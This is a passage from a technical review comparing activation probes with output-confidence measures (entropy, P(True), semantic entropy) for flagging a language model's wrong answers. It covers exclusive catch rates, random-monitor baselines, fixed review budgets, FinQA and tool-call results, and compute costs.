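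The order of the rows also depends on how the researchers trained the probe. The probe in the table usually gave solutions lost at one step a higher chance of being right than recoverable ones. A second probe read the same activations but was trained on the success rates of the continuations, among other changes, and it usually gave the recoverable solutions the higher chance. The miss rates therefore apply only to the probe in the table and don't set a limit on what the activations contain.

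#### Finding the step that went wrong

For Qwen3 4B, a probe trained to locate the step at which a solution was lost did no better than a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the solution's length. That step typically comes 70% to 75% of the way through. The rule came within two steps of the right one in 46.9% of cases, compared with 46.3% for the probe, and none of the probe's ten training runs beat the rule. The probe's accuracy therefore does not show that activations reveal where reasoning fails.

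Averaging five of these probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings, so the activations may hold a little extra information. The probes were also at a disadvantage. Because the researchers recorded token positions incorrectly, about half of the activations meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one. The labels were also noisy because each was based on a small number of continuations.

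### Entropy with trained weights

The comparisons so far mostly compare a trained probe with untrained measures of confidence. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) also trained a classifier on output entropy, using the same labels as the probe, and the probe's advantage nearly disappeared.

One test uses physics problems that contain an irrelevant detail. For example, one problem gives the floor area of the laboratory, then asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s. Qwen 2.5 7B correctly answered 36 J whether the floor area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres, but the probability it assigned to that answer was almost three times as high for the smallest floor as for the largest.

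The researchers built 155 families of four such prompts and used algebra software to confirm that the changing detail could not affect the answer. They called a family sensitive if the model's log-probability for the correct answer was at least 0.5 lower on any of the other prompts than on the first. Half of the 140 labeled families were sensitive.

A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.760 on 135 families, compared with 0.727 for the entropy classifier. The 95% interval for the difference of 0.033 runs from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe could be usefully better or moderately worse than the classifier. Intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, so it would take roughly 1,400 families to distinguish a lead of 0.033 from zero.

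Other results from the same families favour neither method consistently. Adding activations to a baseline of nine other features, including entropy and prompt length, raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for this gain just includes zero. With thresholds set to flag 10% of the stable families, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive ones and entropy missed 64%. The probe's measured performance may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best of 28 layers on the same data.

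Mishra and colleagues also compared the probe with a classifier that used the words of the prompt and scored 0.651. The probe scored 0.11 higher, which would be a comfortable lead if this classifier were the only baseline.

This is evidence about probes in general more than about error detection, because a family can be sensitive whether the model's answers are right or wrong. The model answered all four versions of the kinetic energy problem correctly and all four versions of a torque problem incorrectly, and both families counted as sensitive. Sensitivity is a change in output probability, so entropy may be an unusually good predictor of it.

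### Choosing the comparison for long outputs

For a single next token, output confidence is the main alternative explanation for a probe's success. In a long solution, a probe can also pick up the solution's length, its format, whether it gives a final answer, and the difficulty of the problem. These features all predict errors and can be measured without access to activations. Controlling only for confidence would therefore make the probe seem to add information that these features already provide.

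The best baseline therefore combines everything a monitor could get without reading activations. For a math solution, these inputs include the average and lowest token probabilities, the entropy, the length, whether the solution gives a final answer, and embeddings of the question and solution. Researchers should train several kinds of classifier on these inputs and keep the strongest, as Subhnil and colleagues did with their text features. Adding the probe's score to that classifier then shows what the activations contribute, as in the nested tests for confidence.

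The amount of text available to the baseline can change the conclusion. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) probed a model after it had written 48 tokens of a response. Among responses that had not yet stated an answer, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. However, in a comparison across different questions, the activations did not beat every classifier that read the visible text, so the probe may not have used information that a reader lacked.

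All solutions to a given problem also need to be in either the training data or the test data, not divided between them. Otherwise a probe can learn that a particular problem is usually too hard for the model and recognise it in the test. When Subhnil and colleagues split their data by solution instead of by problem, 97.6% of the test solutions shared a problem with the training data. The probe's AUROC hardly changed, but Qwen3 4B's probe showed a larger gap between how often it missed solutions lost at one step and how often it missed recoverable ones. After controls, it missed the former more often by 8.5 percentage points, compared with 3.7 when the data was split by problem. The researchers had set 8 points as the smallest difference that would count as an effect, so splitting by solution would have produced a finding that splitting by problem did not support.

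Whether to control for problem difficulty depends on what the probe is claimed to detect. A monitor that flags hard problems is useful because most errors occur on them, although a classifier that reads only the question may do this with less compute. A probe claimed to detect mistakes in the solution itself has to rank wrong solutions above right ones *for the same problem*. Testing this requires several attempts at each problem, and only problems with both right and wrong attempts count. In the MATH-500 experiments, no more than 24 of the 50 problems met this condition for any model, so a convincing test would need to start with many more problems.

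## How many extra errors a probe catches in use

An operator who can check only a fixed share of a model's outputs needs to know how many more errors a probe would find. Carmichael reports the exclusive catch because partial correlations and gains in AUROC don't give that number. The exclusive catch is the share of *all* errors that only the probe flags when the probe and a confidence monitor flag the same number of outputs. The monitor flags the outputs with the lowest confidence, and the probe flags those with the highest probe scores.

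For next-token prediction, Carmichael counts a token as an error if its loss is above the median. Half of all tokens are therefore errors by definition, and many of them are not mistakes in any ordinary sense. The columns show the flag rate:

| Model | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.3% | 11.4% | 14.5% | 12.6% |
| GPT-2 124M | 6.9% | 10.8% | 14.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.1% | 9.8% | 13.0% | 12.7% |
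| Qwen 2.5 14B | 6.3% | 10.4% | 13.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9% | 9.7% | 12.0% | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.8% | 8.4% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| *Minimum for random flags* | 4.5% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |

Probes on the two Llama models have by far the weakest signal after controlling for confidence, but at a 20% flag rate they catch nearly as many errors as probes on the other models. Carmichael attributes this to a ceiling set by the structure of the errors. A simpler explanation is that a monitor flagging tokens at random would catch about as many.

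### What a random monitor catches

A monitor that flags a share $f$ of outputs at random will flag about the same share of any group of outputs, including the errors that confidence missed. If confidence caught a share $c$ of all errors, the random monitor's exclusive catch is

$$f\,(1-c)$$

When half of all tokens are errors, a confidence monitor that flags 20% of tokens can catch at most 40% of the errors, even if every flag is correct. A second monitor that flags 20% of tokens at random would then catch another 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, of the errors. If confidence were no better than chance, it would catch 20% of the errors, and the random monitor would add 16%. At this flag rate, all the probes add an amount within or just below this 12–16% range. The last row of the table gives the lower limit for each flag rate, and each Llama model falls below it at least once.

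For GPT-2, Carmichael calculated that a random monitor would catch 8.1% of errors at a 10% flag rate and 13.0% at 20%. The probe caught 10.8% and 14.9%, or 2.7 and 1.9 percentage points more.

Comparing a probe with a random monitor is still not conclusive, because monitors differ in how much their flags overlap with those of confidence. A probe that flags mostly the same tokens as confidence has few extra flags, so its exclusive catch can be below the random figure even if those extra flags are well chosen. A monitor can also raise its exclusive catch just by flagging only tokens that confidence did not. For GPT-2 at a 20% flag rate, flagging at random among the 80% of tokens that confidence left unflagged would give an exclusive catch of about 16% of errors, more than the probe's.

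### The question-answering results

Carmichael also applied the Wikipedia-trained probes, without retraining, to answers from three instruction-trained models. The tasks were SQuAD (questions about a passage), MedQA (medical exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). At a 20% flag rate, the exclusive catch was between 10.9% and 13.4% in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. It was lower for Phi-3 Mini on SQuAD (6.6%) and MedQA (4.1%).

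The 13.4% was for Qwen 2.5 7B on MedQA, where the model got about 40% of the questions wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, that means 400 errors, 200 flags for each monitor, and about 54 errors that only the probe flagged. How many a random monitor would have found depends on how precise confidence was:

- If confidence was no better than chance, 80 of its 200 flags were errors and it missed 320. A random monitor flags a fifth of those, which is 64 errors, or 16% of the total.
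- If all 200 of its flags were errors, it missed the other 200. A random monitor flags 40 of those, or 10% of the total.

If 66% of confidence's flags are correct, confidence misses 268 errors and the random monitor matches the probe. If a smaller share are correct, the random monitor does better than the probe. The 13.4% therefore doesn't show by itself that the probe helps. Carmichael acknowledges that the paper computes no random baseline for these tasks and claims only that the probe and confidence catch different errors.

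The preprint's abstract nevertheless describes the probe as catching about one in eight "confident errors" that confidence misses. That fraction is a share of all errors, not only of those that confidence misses. The errors that only the probe catches also aren't necessarily confident ones, since they only have to fall outside the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence.

### Confident falsehoods

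Carmichael tested the probe on confident errors in TruthfulQA, where a model stated a fluent falsehood with high confidence. The probe's AUROC was 0.499 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.568 for Mistral 7B and 0.556 for Phi-3 Mini, all close to guessing. Yet the exclusive catches for the same models were 12.7%, 10.9% and 13.1%, similar to those on the other tasks. Exclusive catches of this size are therefore poor evidence that a probe can detect confident errors.

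Carmichael concludes that the probes don't detect falsehoods the model has learned, which fits other researchers' difficulty detecting self-consistent errors. But these probes were trained on next-token loss on Wikipedia, so a probe trained on right and wrong answers might still do better.

Confidence alone was also more precise than the probe at every flag rate, so an operator who could use only one of the two should choose confidence. The probe could still be worth adding, but exclusive catch is the wrong measure for deciding whether to add it.

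### Holding the number of flags fixed

Two monitors that each flag 20% of outputs can together flag up to 40%. Some of the extra errors they catch come from checking more outputs, and a confidence monitor alone could also catch more errors if it flagged more outputs.

The random baselines for GPT-2 imply that confidence catches 19% of errors when it flags 10% of tokens and 35% when it flags 20%. Doubling its flag rate therefore catches another 16% of errors, while adding the probe at a 10% flag rate catches another 10.8%. The probe may have needed fewer extra flags, because confidence had also flagged some of the same tokens. But the pair could catch more errors than confidence alone at the same total number of flagged tokens only if confidence had also flagged at least about a third of the probe's tokens.

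*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to compare methods that flag different numbers of cases, although it doesn't involve activation probes. A combined uncertainty score sent 87% of one model's potential errors to human review, up from 69% with the model's own confidence. But it also sent 79% of all cases to review, up from 49%. Choosing the additional cases at random would also have raised the share of potential errors reviewed to 87%.

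A fairer test compares a classifier that uses confidence and entropy with one that also uses the probe's score, as in nested regression. Each classifier flags the same number of new answers, for example the 20% it rates most likely to be wrong. The difference in errors caught is the number of extra errors the probe finds without increasing the number of answers to review.

Running the first classifier with confidence alone as well would show how much of any improvement entropy could have provided.

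### Evidence from financial questions

The closest published test is *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026). Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters each answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, which asks for calculations based on company filings. The probe was a logistic regression trained on right-or-wrong labels, using activations from a layer two thirds of the way through the model, averaged over the whole answer. The main baseline was a classifier trained on the same labels, with P(True) and three measures of token probability as inputs.

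With enough capacity to review 20% of the answers, the monitors caught these shares of the errors:

| Model | Errors counted | P(True) | Combined output signals | Probe | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | All | 37% | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All | 36% | 38% | 38% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | All | 32% | 38% | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | Confident | 23% | 25% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Confident | 7% | 11% | 26% | 16% |
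| Gemma 2 9B | Confident | 22% | 22% | 33% | 34% |

Random review would catch 20% of the errors in every row. For Qwen3 and Gemma, the probe caught more errors than the combined output signals, and the difference is statistically clear. These models got about 30% of the questions wrong, so the probe caught about 20 more errors in every 1,000 answers with the same 200 reviews. For Llama, the probe caught no more errors overall than the combined output signals.

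Wang counts an error as confident if eight further answers to the same question all agreed with it. The combined output signals caught only slightly more of these errors than random review would, and for Llama they caught fewer. The probe caught more than the output signals did for all three models. Its advantage was largest when the model had the right numbers but combined them wrongly or got the sign wrong.

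The two-stage policy spends part of the review budget on the answers that the output signals rate worst and the rest on those with the worst probe scores. It did not reliably improve on the probe alone, but it is a crude way to combine the probe with the output signals. Wang also trained a single classifier on both. Compared with the output signals alone, it raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.09 on FinQA and by 0.01 to 0.02 on TAT-QA, a set of questions about tables in annual reports. Wang does not report how many errors this classifier would catch with a fixed number of reviews.

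This is much better evidence than the exclusive catches, but the baseline leaves out output entropy and the text of the question and answer. The text could matter a great deal. A probe trained on activations from a randomly initialized copy of Qwen3, whose weights contain no information about finance, still had an AUROC of 0.625. A probe applied after the question but before the model began its answer caught 38% of Qwen3's confident errors, nearly as many as the 40% caught by the main probe. Much of the advantage on confident errors may therefore come from recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong.

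The probe also worked poorly outside the task it was trained on. Training it on FinQA and testing it on TAT-QA, or the reverse, lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the output signals. This makes it less surprising that Carmichael's Wikipedia-trained probes had weak results on question answering.

### Other studies that combine the signals

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, used logistic regression to combine an entropy score with the output of a probe trained to predict whether the answer would be correct. They tested four models on three sets of general and medical questions. They had the system decline the riskiest questions and measured the error rate among the answers it gave. The combination usually had a lower error rate than entropy alone for the same share of questions answered.

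One of the entropy scores, semantic entropy, comes from sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they spread over the groups. Many of Qwen3 4B's answers to trivia questions, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. The probe gave these answers different scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. With the entropy scores alone, Ministral 8B could not get its error rate on biomedical questions down to 15% without declining to answer nearly all of them, but adding the probe lowered the error rate it could reach. The clearest exception to the overall pattern was on the hardest medical questions, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help meet a target error rate.

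A probe can also be worth adding when it only matches entropy. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) analyzed a Qwen model's wrong answers and abstentions. Over all questions, the AUROC was 0.877 for a probe and 0.879 for first-token entropy, and combining the two improved on entropy by 0.07.

#### Tool calls

Confidence matters when a model can act through software, because an incorrect command may delete files or spend money. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) converted the activations at each intermediate layer into a draft of the command and measured how similar each draft was to the final command. A classifier combined these similarities with the model's raw confidence. The baselines were raw confidence and two versions of it recalibrated to match how often the model is right.

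The system earned one point for executing a correct command, none for doing nothing, and a penalty for executing a wrong one. MICE improved the score when the penalty was at least as large as the reward. When the penalty was a ninth of the reward, executing almost everything was close to optimal, and MICE and the recalibrated baselines all scored 0.356 for Llama 3 8B. These results are good evidence that intermediate layers add useful information beyond what the command's probability provides, but MICE is not a linear probe on activations, and the baselines did not include entropy.

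Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, trained classifiers on the activations themselves, for six models and three tasks. They scored decisions to trust or reject an output with

$$\text{EURO}(u)=\frac{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right, trusted}}+u\,N_{\text{wrong, rejected}}}{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right}}+u\,N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Each $N$ is a number of outputs. The value $u$ is the confidence required to trust an output, so a riskier task has a higher $u$ and gives more credit for rejecting errors. A score of 1 means that every decision was correct. Averaged over all values of $u$, the scores were:

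| Source of confidence | Multiple choice | Tool calls | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output confidence | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Best recalibrated confidence | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Middle-layer activations | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

For tool calls, recalibration accounts for most of the improvement over raw confidence, and activations add another 0.09. Activations add 0.03 on multiple choice and almost nothing on summaries. But these classifiers replace confidence, so the table doesn't show how well the two would work together.

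#### A stronger baseline

The apparent value of a probe also depends on how much of the output the baseline uses. Li and colleagues varied only the answer text in their combined multiple-choice baseline. Adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.060 when the answer text was just the option Llama 3.1 8B had chosen, and by 0.039 when it also included the model's full response. The AUROC with activations was nearly the same in both cases, so the larger gain came from the weaker baseline.

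### The cost of monitoring

A linear probe adds almost no computation. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, while a probe on 4,096 activation values needs about 8,000. More elaborate probes can also add little time. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) reports that its detector takes 0.013 seconds per query, about 2% of the 0.64 seconds Qwen3 14B took to write the answer.

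Max softmax probability and entropy take similarly little compute, but P(True) requires a second pass through the model, on a prompt that repeats the question and answer. Semantic entropy requires several complete answers and, according to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), another model to check whether they mean the same thing.

*HalluSAE* (2026) estimates that methods which compare several sampled answers use 5 to 10 times as much compute as normal generation. It estimates 1.1 times for entropy and 2.3 times for its own detector, which runs a sparse autoencoder. Detectors that read the activations of a separate model fall in between. In *Grounding Probes*, running the second model takes 60 to 198 milliseconds per sample, while detectors based on sampling take seconds.

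Sampling several answers takes more computation than running a probe but doesn't always detect errors better. In Wang's experiments, the probe had a higher AUROC than agreement among eight sampled answers in three of six model-dataset combinations. On trivia questions, Phillips and colleagues found that semantic entropy did better than their probe for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 against 0.813) and Ministral 8B, worse for Qwen3 4B (0.844 against 0.888), and equally well for Gemma 3 4B.

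To use a probe, an operator has to run the model on their own hardware or have a provider that exposes activations. They also need answers labeled right or wrong for each task, and Wang's transfer results suggest that a probe trained on one task may not work on the next. Max softmax probability, entropy and P(True) can rank answers without labels, but a classifier that combines them needs labels.
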